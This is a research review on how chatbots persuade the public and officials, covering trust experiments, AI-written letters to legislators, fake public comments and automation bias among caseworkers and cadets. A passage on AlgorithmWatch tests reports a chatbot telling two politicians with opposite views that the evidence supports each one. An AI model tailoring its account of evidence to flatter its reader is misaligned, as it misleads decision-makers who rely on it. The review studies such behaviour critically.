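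That manipulation improves on earlier research, which struggled to show that similarity causes trust. In *More Similar Values, More Trust* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021), 89 people played a game in which five artificial agents, designed to match each player's values to different degrees, gave advice on rescuing a hostage. Players trusted an agent more when they saw it as similar to themselves (a correlation of 0.46). But players didn't rate the agent designed to be the closest match as the most similar, so the design had failed. The correlation could mean that people felt similar to agents they already trusted.

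People can trust a chatbot more without being persuaded by it more. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) measured both in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*. They had 1,000 people in the UK spend three to five minutes discussing a proposal, such as higher taxes for the rich or quotas for women in leadership, with GPT-5. They randomly chose whether the assistant argued for or against the proposal, and made it either extroverted or introverted.

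Participants rated an assistant as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. The correlations between their earlier opinions and their ratings were modest, at about 0.2 to 0.3. A matching personality did not raise the ratings, and introverts trusted the introverted assistant less than extroverts did.

When Eder and colleagues compared opinions before and after the conversation, they found that people changed their minds more after talking to an assistant that disagreed with them, even though they rated it as less persuasive. In the party-warning experiment, by contrast, perceived persuasiveness and actual persuasion both fell. Ratings of persuasiveness therefore don't always move in the same direction as actual persuasion, and we can't tell whether they do from a study that collects only ratings.

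Part of the British result follows from the study's design. An assistant that agrees with you can only make your opinion stronger. Eder and colleagues note that only 3% of participants had already reached the end of the scale, so nearly everyone had room to become more extreme. But people who give a strong answer often give a milder one when asked again. This drift looks like persuasion if the assistant disagreed with them and like a failure to persuade if it agreed. The researchers had no group that discussed an unrelated topic, so they couldn't separate the drift from the effect of the conversation.

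The experiment also can't show whether shared values help change someone's mind, because the assistant that shared a participant's opinion never argued against it. To test this, a chatbot would have to share someone's general politics but disagree with them about a particular issue. For example, a left-wing chatbot might try to talk a left-wing voter out of supporting rent control.

*Artificial Ideologies*, a conference paper from August 2026, reports two experiments on assistants that share their users' views. In the first, 483 people used an assistant that either shared their views or presented itself as neutral. They thought the assistant that agreed with them was more objective than the neutral one, and this went along with a greater willingness to let it make decisions. In the second, 636 people used one of the two kinds of assistant, which argued against their view on a zoning measure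 before they voted on it. Liberals who received its recommendation were less likely to support the measure, but conservatives' votes didn't change. Conservatives had been the more responsive group in the first experiment, at least on politics and race, so here too greater trust didn't go with greater influence. The abstract doesn't include the most important comparison here, which is whether the assistant that shared people's views changed more votes than the neutral one.

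The last of the five studies in *When AI is (not) in your camp* included real donations. Among people who had never heard of a particular charity, the chatbot's recommendation influenced their donations, as Lupia and McCubbins would expect of listeners with no information of their own. But this result is exploratory and concerns only the effect of the recommendation. It doesn't establish that a chatbot with matching politics raises more money than a neutral one.

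### Messages in the voice of a fellow partisan

*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports an older experiment, run in late 2023, that did measure opinion change. GPT-4 wrote short messages about vaccine mandates, deportations and whether American elections are rigged. The researchers told the model to adopt the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or a partisan Republican, or gave it no persona. Each of the 4,955 participants read three messages, except for a control group that read none.

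On average, messages in the voice of the reader's own party were no more persuasive than messages in the other party's voice or with no party voice. The average differences were all under two points on a 100-point scale, and chance could explain them. The exceptions were two arguments associated with the right. A matching voice made the case that elections are rigged 4.3 points more persuasive and the case against vaccine mandates 3.7 points more persuasive.

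The experiment is weak evidence that people don't care whether an AI shares their politics, because many readers probably never noticed its politics. The researchers had told GPT-4 to avoid any open sign of its party, and readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time. The experiment therefore tested the effect of partisan language more than the effect of readers' belief that the source shared their politics. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues accept that open party cues might have been more persuasive.

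Chatbots can also influence people who don't share their political slant. *Just a few chats with a biased AI* (Petrova, 2025) describes research in which politically biased chatbots swayed users after a few exchanges, whichever party the users supported. A warning to expect bias may put people off more than the bias itself.

### A Chinese chatbot and the company behind it

People judging whose side a chatbot is on may also consider the company or country that made it. Liu and colleagues tested this in April 2026 with 403 Americans. Half read about DiscoveryAI, described as a new model from an American company, and half read about ZhengheAI, described as a new model from a Chinese company. Both groups actually talked to GPT-4o, which argued against each participant's view on one of two statements, either that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or that social media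 makes people stupid.

Opinions moved towards the chatbot's position by an average of 10.4 points out of 100, with no clear difference between the two labels. Participants trusted the Chinese model's intentions less, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but thought it was just as capable. Their distrust didn't show in the conversations. Only 10 of participants' 1,209 messages insulted the AI or its origin, and both these insults and conceded points were about equally common under the two labels. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who couldn't remember the model's name or country, so the remaining participants had noticed the label.

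Surprisingly, a Chinese label had no clear effect, although a paragraph about party bias reduced persuasion by a quarter. Liu and colleagues suggest that Americans may feel more hostile to the other party than to a distant rival country. That could be part of the explanation, but the messages also differed in content. The party warning said that ChatGPT was biased against views like the participants' own and told them to watch for it, while the national introduction read like an advertisement and described both models as state of the art. After the conversation, participants rated the Chinese chatbot about as objective as the American one, so the label may have failed because it didn't convince them that the chatbot was biased.

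The topics probably mattered too. Users have an obvious reason to distrust a model's claims about taxes if it favours the other party, but a Chinese company has no obvious reason to mislead them about whether social media makes people stupid. Liu and colleagues expect that a Chinese label might have more effect in a conversation about trade or Taiwan.

Liu and colleagues' test could also have missed a national label effect as large as that of the strongest party warning. They found that any difference between the labels was smaller than 0.28 standard deviations, the smallest effect their study could reliably detect, but the party warning's effect was only 0.22 standard deviations. This comparison is rough because the two studies calculated these figures differently. The conversations give somewhat stronger evidence against a label effect of that size. When a language model rated how far participants'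 stated positions moved from the first message to the last, any difference between the labels was smaller than 0.20 standard deviations. However, these ratings only modestly matched the change in participants' own survey answers.

Evidence about other kinds of institutional trust is thin. *In AI We Trust* (2025) reports a nationally representative survey in which Americans who trusted key actors to manage AI responsibly were also more supportive of AI. The link differed between liberals and conservatives. But supporting AI is different from being persuaded by it, and a survey can't show whether the trust or the support came first. Adding the facts about Altman to a warning tested more directly whether a company's leadership matters, and it had little further effect. None of these experiments compared a chatbot from a public agency with the same chatbot from a private company.

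### Does being on the same side add anything?

These results could mean that people find a chatbot more persuasive if they think it shares their interests than if it seems neutral. They could instead mean that people listen to a chatbot unless they believe it is against them.

The party-warning experiment can't show which reading is right, because it compared a hostile source with one that most people had no strong views about, and no group read that ChatGPT favoured their own party. The trust studies suggest that a friendly source has some advantage, since people in *Artificial Ideologies* considered an assistant that shared their views more objective than a neutral one. But nobody has clearly shown that this advantage extends to changing opinions. In the role-play experiment, friendly messages were no more persuasive than neutral ones, but unfriendly messages were no less persuasive either,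 so the cues were probably too faint to test either reading.

The transcripts suggest that a friendly label does little to make a chatbot more persuasive, although in theory it should help. In the earlier example of a chatbot that recommends a policy, the label would add nothing only if the listener were already certain of the chatbot's motives. But if warnings work by making people argue back, a friendly label may have little resistance to reduce, because most people don't argue very hard with a chatbot in the first place.

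On balance, the second reading has better support, because a warning had the only clear effect on opinions. But this evidence is weak, since researchers have tested hostile sources much more directly than friendly ones.

Researchers could separate the two readings by repeating DiGiuseppe and Robison's study with an additional group that reads that ChatGPT leans towards their own party, in the same words as the hostile warning. Another group would talk to ChatGPT about something unrelated, to show how much opinions drift on their own. In every other group, ChatGPT would argue against the participant's view. If the group told that ChatGPT favours their party moved further than the group told nothing about its leanings, shared interests make ChatGPT more persuasive. If these two groups moved equally far and the warned group moved less, hostility makes ChatGPT less persuasive, but shared interests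 do not make it more so.

The topics would have to be ones on which the parties don't take sides. Otherwise a chatbot that supposedly leaned towards the participant's party would often be arguing against its own bias, and people might believe it for that reason. The researchers should also ask participants how accurate they think ChatGPT is, because a message about bias can make a source seem less reliable even when the bias is in the reader's favour. The groups would also have to be larger. With DiGiuseppe and Robison's level of precision, each group would need about 1,100 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect of friendly bias half as large as that of their strongest warning.

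Even if friendliness doesn't make a chatbot more persuasive within a conversation, it could still affect who gets persuaded, because a chatbot can only change the minds of people who use it. *When AI is (not) in your camp* found that people were more willing to use a chatbot that seemed similar to them.

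## Elected officials who read AI-written letters and use chatbots

The experiments described so far measured the opinions of the general public. Throughout 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, ran a large experiment on elected officials. They tested whether legislators would treat machine-written letters as real mail from voters, and did not try to change the legislators' minds about policy. They used GPT-3, which was then OpenAI's most advanced language model and is much weaker than current ones.

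### Letters to state legislators

Students wrote letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes, taking either a right-wing or left-wing position. The researchers trained GPT-3 on 12 of these letters, one for each side of each issue, and had it write 100 new ones per side. They made up senders from lists of common American first names and surnames. They also phoned about 30 legislative offices to ask how much email they received, so they could space out the letters and avoid looking like spam. A program then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,100 state legislators, roughly five each.

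*Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) reports that legislators' offices answered 17.3% of the students' letters and 15.4% of GPT-3's, a small but statistically significant difference. *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* (Kreps and Kriner, Brookings) breaks the results down by issue. On gun control and health care, the two kinds of letter had almost identical response rates. On education, GPT-3's letters got more replies, though this could be chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, their response rate was about 4 percentage points lower than the students'. If the letters were spread evenly over the six issues, chance alone could produce a gap of about two points on any one of them, so GPT-3 may have been at a slight disadvantage on gun control and health care too.

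A reply is weak evidence that an office believed a letter was genuine, because offices may answer letters they have doubts about, and it doesn't show how a legislator will vote. Offices also ignored more than 80% of the students' letters, so silence doesn't mean that someone had spotted a fake. The researchers didn't ask legislators to guess who had written each letter or measure whether the letters affected their decisions. The headline of Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023) therefore goes beyond what the experiment tested.

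Some of the replies suggest that the reader was fooled. One letter came from "Margaret", supposedly a 15-year-old whose friend had had an abortion, and a legislator thanked her by name for her support. Another came from "Rebecca Johnson", who claimed to be a single father. The legislator who received it asked about the name but also agreed with the letter and requested a meeting. GPT-3 had particular trouble keeping its right-wing letters on gun control consistent, yet its gun control letters got replies as often as the students' did, so such contradictions don't seem to have reduced replies much.

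After the experiment, the researchers told some legislators about it and asked how they recognised fake letters. Several mentioned a lack of local details. Others represented such small districts that they didn't answer people whose names they didn't know. The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* quotes a legislator from a poorer district who found the AI letters too formal and said constituents there "write like they talk".

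Most of these clues would also expose a letter that a Cornell student wrote for a stranger's district. The experiment compared two kinds of invented constituents, and real constituents might get more replies than either. A campaign with a voter database could use real names and streets, which would remove the best clues. Current models make fewer slips like "Rebecca Johnson", so repeating the experiment today would probably show a smaller gap.

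### How false letters mislead

A fake letter can influence an official even if its argument is weak. Officials have long treated letters as a sign that voters care about an issue, because writing one takes some effort. A language model removes that effort, so the number of letters becomes a poor guide to how many people care.

Suppose that 100 residents write to a council member about a new cycle lane, 60 in favour and 40 against. An opponent adds 100 machine-written letters, so that 140 of the 200 letters are now against. If she takes the letters at face value, she will think that 70% of the people who care about the lane oppose it, when 60% support it. If she then learns that half of the letters are fake but can't tell which ones, anywhere from 0 to 60 of the 100 real letters could be in favour. She therefore learns very little from her mail, and the residents who wrote to her have lost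 their influence.

Campaigns sent officials fake public comments before language models were good enough to help write them. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its plans to change net neutrality rules, which require internet providers to treat all traffic equally. An organised campaign sent more than 8 million on one side, and one college student sent 7 million on the other. The fakes were easy to detect because only 6% of all the comments were unique, but a language model can make every comment different.

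It is much harder to show that such a campaign changed a decision. In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air pollution agency voted 7–5 against fees designed to move buyers from gas heaters to electric ones. Before the vote, it had received more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. Most of its agenda items attract fewer than ten comments. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a *Los Angeles Times* report carried by GovTech.

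The evidence is weaker than that headline suggests. CiviClick has since denied using AI in this campaign, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Agency staff contacted 172 people whose names appeared on the emails. Only five answered, and three of them knew nothing about the emails. People whose names were misused may be more likely to answer, so we can't conclude that three-fifths of the emails were fake. The board also had other reasons to vote no. Almost 40 local governments opposed the fees, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge them in court. If two members had changed their votes, the result would have been reversed, so even a slight influence could have mattered, but outsiders can't tell whether the emails had any.

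False letters may also matter less than Kreps and Kriner fear if politicians don't act on what voters tell them. Based on a randomised trial in Pakistan, Golden, Gulzar and Sonnet suggest that a lack of information may not be the main reason politicians' actions differ from voters' wishes.

### Whether officials respond to evidence

AI systems can also influence officials by supplying evidence about policies. This would have little effect if officials decided purely on ideology, as many people assume. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an online experiment by Daniel Bergan and three colleagues at Michigan State University that tested this assumption. The participants were 232 elected local officials in the United States, including mayors, council members, county commissioners and school board members.

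The researchers chose two policies that conservatives tend to favour, focused deterrence (a strategy for reducing crime) and stand-your-ground laws on self-defence, and two that liberals tend to favour, cash assistance and rent control. Each official read about two of the four policies, and the researchers randomly assigned either strong or weak evidence. All the evidence was real, but the strong evidence came from several studies with large samples, while the weak evidence came from a single small study or an anecdote. For cash assistance, the strong message cited reviews of US programmes that found no link between the assistance and people working less, and the weak message cited a local news story about a small programme in Birmingham, Alabama.

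Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, and weak evidence hardly changed it. One point is a large effect, equivalent to about 17 points on a 100-point scale. The gains were similar for conservative and liberal policies.

Ideology affected how convincing officials found the evidence on two of the four policies and made little difference on the other two. On rent control, conservatives were more likely than liberals to find weak evidence convincing, but the two groups agreed about strong evidence. On cash assistance, conservatives were less convinced than liberals even by strong evidence. The article doesn't say whether conservatives and liberals changed their support for the policies by different amounts.

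The sample is a bigger problem. The researchers took their contacts from a database of more than 15,000 local officials. If they invited all of them, fewer than 2% took part, and officials who volunteer for a study about evidence may be unusually interested in evidence. Local officials also deal with issues that attract less national attention than those before Congress, and members of Congress may face much stronger party pressure.

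Encouragingly, officials distinguished between good and bad support for a claim when AI supplied the evidence, but they read only the evidence that the researchers had selected. Strong evidence raised support for rent control by more than a point, although most academic economists reject the idea that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The studies may have concerned some other benefit, such as helping tenants stay in their homes, but an official who read only that message would still have missed an important objection. A chatbot arguing for one side could also leave out important objections while accurately summarizing large studies.

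Officials may also be worse judges of evidence than this experiment suggests. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors from six Western democracies. The officials gave less weight to unrepresentative samples, imprecise estimates and mere correlations, but most still treated unreliable evidence as informative.

Who delivers the evidence also seems to matter. In a nationwide field experiment by García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues, *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, think tanks and newspapers with opposing ideologies, and a research institution without an obvious one, told local policymakers about the same cheap, effective and non-ideological policy. Adoption was 65% higher when the institution shared the policymakers' ideology. If 10 towns in 100 would otherwise have adopted the policy,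 that would mean six or seven more. Unlike the experiments on chatbots and shared politics, this one measured real decisions by officials. The result makes it more plausible that an AI's apparent politics would affect officials too, though a think tank has a reputation and allies that a chatbot doesn't.

In *GenAI*, Burlacu describes an experiment in which 813 Italian policymakers chose between summaries of scientific evidence that differed in cost, delivery time and who had produced them. They strongly disliked summaries that AI had produced alone, even when these were cheaper and faster, but they preferred AI summaries with expert review to summaries by experts alone. They were more willing to accept AI when they read that the model had passed validation for this task. The policymakers were choosing what to order, and we don't know whether they would have believed a validated summary more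 once they had read it. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that calling an AI an expert hardly affects the public.

### What is known about chatbots in government

Officials use chatbots, but there are few records of what they ask or what they do with the answers. In 2026, AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the effects of algorithms on society, published *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a study of chatbot use in the German, Swiss and British governments. The study draws on public registers, freedom-of-information requests and small tests of chatbots.

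The requests for politicians' chatbot prompts produced little. In Britain, the magazine *New Scientist* obtained seven questions that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT, such as which podcasts he should appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government then rejected broader requests as "vexatious". AlgorithmWatch asked for the prompts of the German chancellor and two ministers. The digital ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used AI chatbots in his official role. But Wildberger had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often used them for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He would give a chatbot his rough ideas, ask it to organise them and add two or three more, think about the result, and repeat this four or five times. The research ministry gave a similar reply about its minister, and the chancellor's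 office had not answered when AlgorithmWatch published.

The ministry's reply and Wildberger's own account could both be true if the ministry counts his chatbot sessions as private. AlgorithmWatch objects that a minister's thinking is hard to separate from his job, which seems right. If he proposes an idea at work that a chatbot suggested to him in a private session, a search of official records would not reveal its source. However, his account shows only that a chatbot contributes ideas, not which ones he kept or whether he would have thought of them anyway.

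AlgorithmWatch also tested how the details in a prompt affect the answer, since some government guidance advises officials to mention whom they are briefing. In one test, a chatbot drafted replies to two politicians' offices that had both asked what the evidence on AI regulation most strongly supported. It told the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and the office of Friedrich Merz, the centre-right chancellor, that it favoured caution. The chatbot rated its confidence as "medium" in both replies.

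AlgorithmWatch's *Summary* attributes reversals like this to changes in details such as a minister's name. But in this example, the emails also expressed different opinions. Esken's office wrote that it supported strong regulation and worried about market concentration, while Merz's office worried about the cost of compliance. The chatbot may have been responding to these opinions rather than the names. To find out, AlgorithmWatch would have to send identical emails under both names. The prompt also asked the chatbot to be as helpful as possible to each recipient, which encourages it to take their side. AlgorithmWatch acknowledges that similar changes did not always have this effect and that its tests were too small to show how common reversals are.

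Even with these limits, the example suggests a different risk from the one in the persuasion experiments, where a chatbot moved people towards a position the researchers had chosen. The same chatbot could tell each of two politicians with opposite views that the evidence supports their side. Neither would change their mind, but both might become more confident and less willing to compromise.

In another test, a chatbot rated the strength of an argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1. It gave the argument 0.78 when it was attributed to a university economics institute and 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The chatbot treated the attribution to the foundation as unlikely. A false attribution wouldn't make the argument weaker, though it's reasonable to suspect one. If the attribution is genuine, the argument deserves more credit,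 because the foundation is arguing against its own position. An official who relied on the chatbot's rating could therefore underrate a real concession from an opponent.

AlgorithmWatch complains that government guidance requires human oversight without explaining what the humans should look for. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* (Helming and Marsh, June 2026) offers more specific guidelines. Under these, one named person is responsible for each use of a chatbot that could affect a decision and keeps a short record of what they accepted or challenged, which a second person checks. The guidelines also recommend swap tests, in which the official repeats a question with a different audience or source to see whether the conclusion changes. This would catch both of the problems above, but it would miss a bias that appears in every version of the answer, so officials would still need evidence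 from outside the chatbot. The guidelines illustrate the procedure with an invented transport department, and nobody has yet tested whether it improves real decisions.

### Did a chatbot write the US tariff formula?

The most famous alleged case of a chatbot influencing a government involves the tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025, which were very high for some poor countries that buy few American goods. Observers worked out a formula that reproduced the rates, then noticed that several chatbots gave the same formula, with warnings that it was crude and risky, when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch suggests that the administration took the formula from a chatbot, but calls the example "admittedly unprovable".

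The match is weak evidence that officials used a chatbot. Someone in the administration may have asked one, but the formula is simple enough that an official in a hurry could have invented it. Chatbots learn from what people have written, so the officials and the chatbots may also have taken the idea from the same sources. Dated prompts or early drafts could show whether an official used a chatbot, but nobody has published any. Even if an official did copy the formula from a chatbot, that would show that the chatbot influenced how the government calculated the tariffs, not that it persuaded anyone to impose them.

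### The missing experiment

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published experiment in which a conversational AI argues with sitting policymakers or their staff. Some studies come close. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compares the reasoning of six language models with official explanations of Romanian bills, but it doesn't test the politicians who might use them. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2023), participants played legislative staff answering constituents' letters, with an AI that only helped them write. Those who got suggestions one sentence at a time felt more in control than those who got whole drafts, but took longer.

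We can't assume that officials would show the roughly 10-point effects found among the public. Officials often know more about a policy and have taken public positions that would be embarrassing to abandon, so they may be harder to persuade. But they also have to decide on many subjects they know little about, often quickly, and may use the same assistant every day, which could make them easier to persuade. We can't tell from studies of paid volunteers which set of factors matters more, so we don't know whether the effect on officials is larger or smaller.

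Knowing how much AI changed officials' opinions would not let us predict their votes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* studied the public and found no correlation between how much AI changed people's attitudes and how much it changed their behaviour. A chatbot may also influence a minister who never uses it, because an adviser used it to prepare the minister's briefing.

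A first experiment would be feasible with local officials like those in Bergan and colleagues' study. Half could discuss a policy with a chatbot that argues for it, and half could discuss something unrelated. If officials' ratings of the policy had a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale, a study of 232 officials could reliably detect an effect of about 11 points. A third group could read the same facts in a short briefing, to test whether the conversation itself matters. Researchers could then track how the officials vote if the policy comes before them. They would have to either tell the officials the chatbot's purpose beforehand or justify secretly lobbying elected representatives, which raises harder ethical questions than sending them a few fake letters.

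## Caseworkers, civil servants and soldiers who receive AI advice

Several teams have tested professionals who receive a recommendation from an AI and then decide for themselves. Some of these experiments use questions with a correct answer, so researchers can look for both automation bias and algorithm aversion in the same people. Nobody seems to have tested a chatbot that argues with sitting policymakers.

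### Questions about food benefits

In *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who had about four years' experience on average. The caseworkers help people apply for SNAP, the US benefit once known as food stamps, but don't decide who receives it.

Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The questions were hard because the researchers based them on mistakes that government auditors often find. Of the 125 caseworkers, 31 answered alone, and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question. The suggestions appeared letter by letter, as if a chatbot were typing, but the researchers had prepared them in advance so that they could set each chatbot's accuracy at one of ten levels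 between 53% and 100% and assign caseworkers to these conditions at random. They asked everyone not to use Google or other tools.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even the worst chatbots helped, because they were right at least as often as caseworkers who answered alone. But these averages don't show what happened when a suggestion was wrong. To measure this, Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions on which at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. They classed questions as easy, medium or hard by how well caseworkers without a chatbot answered them.

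| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% | 36% |

The last column is calculated from the others. On easy questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by about 45. A chatbot therefore has to be right more than four times as often as it is wrong, or about 81% of the time, before it does more good than harm. On hard questions, it only has to be right about one time in six. The figure for easy questions is rough, since there were only four of them, but the pattern makes sense because someone who already knows the answer gains little from a correct suggestion and can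 still be misled by a wrong one.

The result for easy questions comes close to proving automation bias. Three-quarters of the caseworkers who worked alone got these questions right, so many of those who accepted a wrong suggestion must have known enough to reject it. On hard questions, caseworkers without a chatbot did no better than chance. Those who followed a wrong suggestion on these questions made a mistake, but they weren't showing automation bias, because they had little knowledge that would have led them to reject it.

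### Why better chatbots brought smaller gains

Caseworkers who saw only correct chatbot suggestions could have scored 100% by accepting all of them, but they scored 65% on hard questions. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau" because caseworkers' accuracy levelled off as the chatbots' accuracy approached 100%. The researchers attribute the plateau to a lack of trust.

Caseworkers with better chatbots didn't hold back more, although the name suggests that people do. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and the researchers found no significant difference in agreement between good and bad chatbots. If people follow a fixed share of suggestions, their accuracy will fall further behind the chatbot's as it improves, even if they trust it no less. The levelling off is also uncertain, because only 17 caseworkers had a chatbot in the middle range.

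The caseworkers' main problem was that they couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. Like the students who kept following an assistant that was always wrong, they never learned which answers were correct. Accepting every suggestion would have been reckless from their point of view, because they couldn't know whether their chatbot was perfect or wrong almost half the time.

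Caseworkers' years on the job were only weakly related to their accuracy. They took a median of about 37 seconds per question with a suggestion and 38 without.

The experiment probably overstates how much a chatbot would help in an ordinary office. The researchers picked the best suggestions available, and the caseworkers didn't have to work out how to phrase a question. A real chatbot built for these caseworkers answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% of a sample that it had to answer in its own words. The caseworkers without a chatbot were also at a disadvantage because they couldn't look up the rules, as they could at work.

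### Advice that matches a stereotype

Caseworkers may follow AI advice more often for some kinds of client than for others. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, reports three Dutch experiments that tested this, with between 605 and 1,345 participants each. They found no automation bias, as participants overrode an algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it. But participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence.

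Ordinary citizens showed this pattern, and they treated advice from a human expert in much the same way. The civil servants in the third and largest experiment didn't show it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think officials had become more alert to the problem after a recent scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. They may be right, but an experiment run after the scandal can't show how the same officials would have behaved before it, or how long their caution will last.

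Selective adherence can lead to unfair decisions even when the algorithm is fair. Suppose that software wrongly flags 10 people from the majority and 10 from a minority for benefit fraud. An official checks the flags and overrules eight of those against the majority but only five of those against the minority. She has corrected most of the software's mistakes, and an auditor who looked only at how often she overruled it would probably be reassured. But five people from the minority still face false accusations, compared with two from the majority, and her review caused that difference.

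### How often people change their answer

In two well-known military cases, people rejected a machine's output. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system showed an incoming American nuclear attack, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction (Horowitz, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*). In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). Counting how often people overrule machines would not distinguish Petrov's correct decision from the crew's mistaken one.

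Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten rounds, each with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the recommendation was right and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing.

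The switch rate is the percentage of chances to change an answer that people took. Here participants had 80,158 chances and switched 23% of the time, or about 18,400 times.

Horowitz and Kahn expected a little knowledge of AI to be more dangerous than none. They scored each participant on knowledge, familiarity and experience, then estimated with a statistical model how often people with each score would switch their answer after AI advice. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the lowest scores, peaked at 25% further up the scale, and fell to 16% for those with the highest. They interpret this as aversion to AI among people who know nothing about it, automation bias among those who know a little, and more balanced judgement among those who know a lot.

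The switch rate alone can't establish this. Suppose two people each disagree with an AI 20 times, and the AI is right 10 of those times. If each person switches five times, one always to the right answer and the other always to the wrong one, both have a switch rate of 25%. Similarly, the drop from 25% to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people followed less bad advice, less good advice, or less of both. The group at the top of the scale was also small, with only 25 participants answering both quiz questions about AI correctly.

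Better evidence comes from whether the switches improved people's answers. Among people who had done badly in practice and knew little about AI, only about half of the switches that changed whether an answer was right went from wrong to right. The share was nearly 70% among those who had done badly but knew a lot about AI. This supports the view that knowledge helps people use advice well, although people who know a lot about AI may also differ in other ways, such as general education.

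People's confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who had got every practice round right switched about 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who had got none right. This is sensible because people who are bad at a task have more to gain from help. Describing the AI as extensively tested had a smaller effect, increasing switching by less than two percentage points on average.

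### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public in both sets of figures the paper reports. Its descriptive tables give switch rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, while its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, presumably because the two sets count different things.

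To separate good advice from bad, the researchers looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| Easier rounds with advice from an AI | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch to follow correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

Kahn and colleagues call the second row automation bias and the third algorithm aversion. On this reading, cadets were much less likely to accept bad advice but just as likely to refuse good advice.

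The percentages for automation bias look low because they include rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could have followed wrong advice. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that 18.2% of the public and 8.3% of cadets would follow it. The ratio between the two groups stayed about the same.

The aversion figures are harder to trust. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But everyone had five easier rounds, and an AI gave the advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, which makes about 1,560 rounds for the public and 524 for the cadets, whether or not the AI contradicted them. The totals in the table are almost the same, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, someone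 who was right from the start, heard the AI agree and kept their answer may have counted as rejecting good advice, and the 45% would be a poor measure of aversion.

The result for wrong advice doesn't have this problem, because it counts only people who switched from a right answer to a wrong one. If anything, it may understate the cadets' advantage, because they were probably right more often to begin with and so had more chances to be misled.

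Whether military training explains the difference is less clear. In practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52%, barely better than chance. The gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this. But the cadets all attended a selective American academy, and they took part three years after the public did, with ChatGPT released in between. They were also students with an average age of about 23, so the experiment provides little evidence about officers who have used such systems for years.

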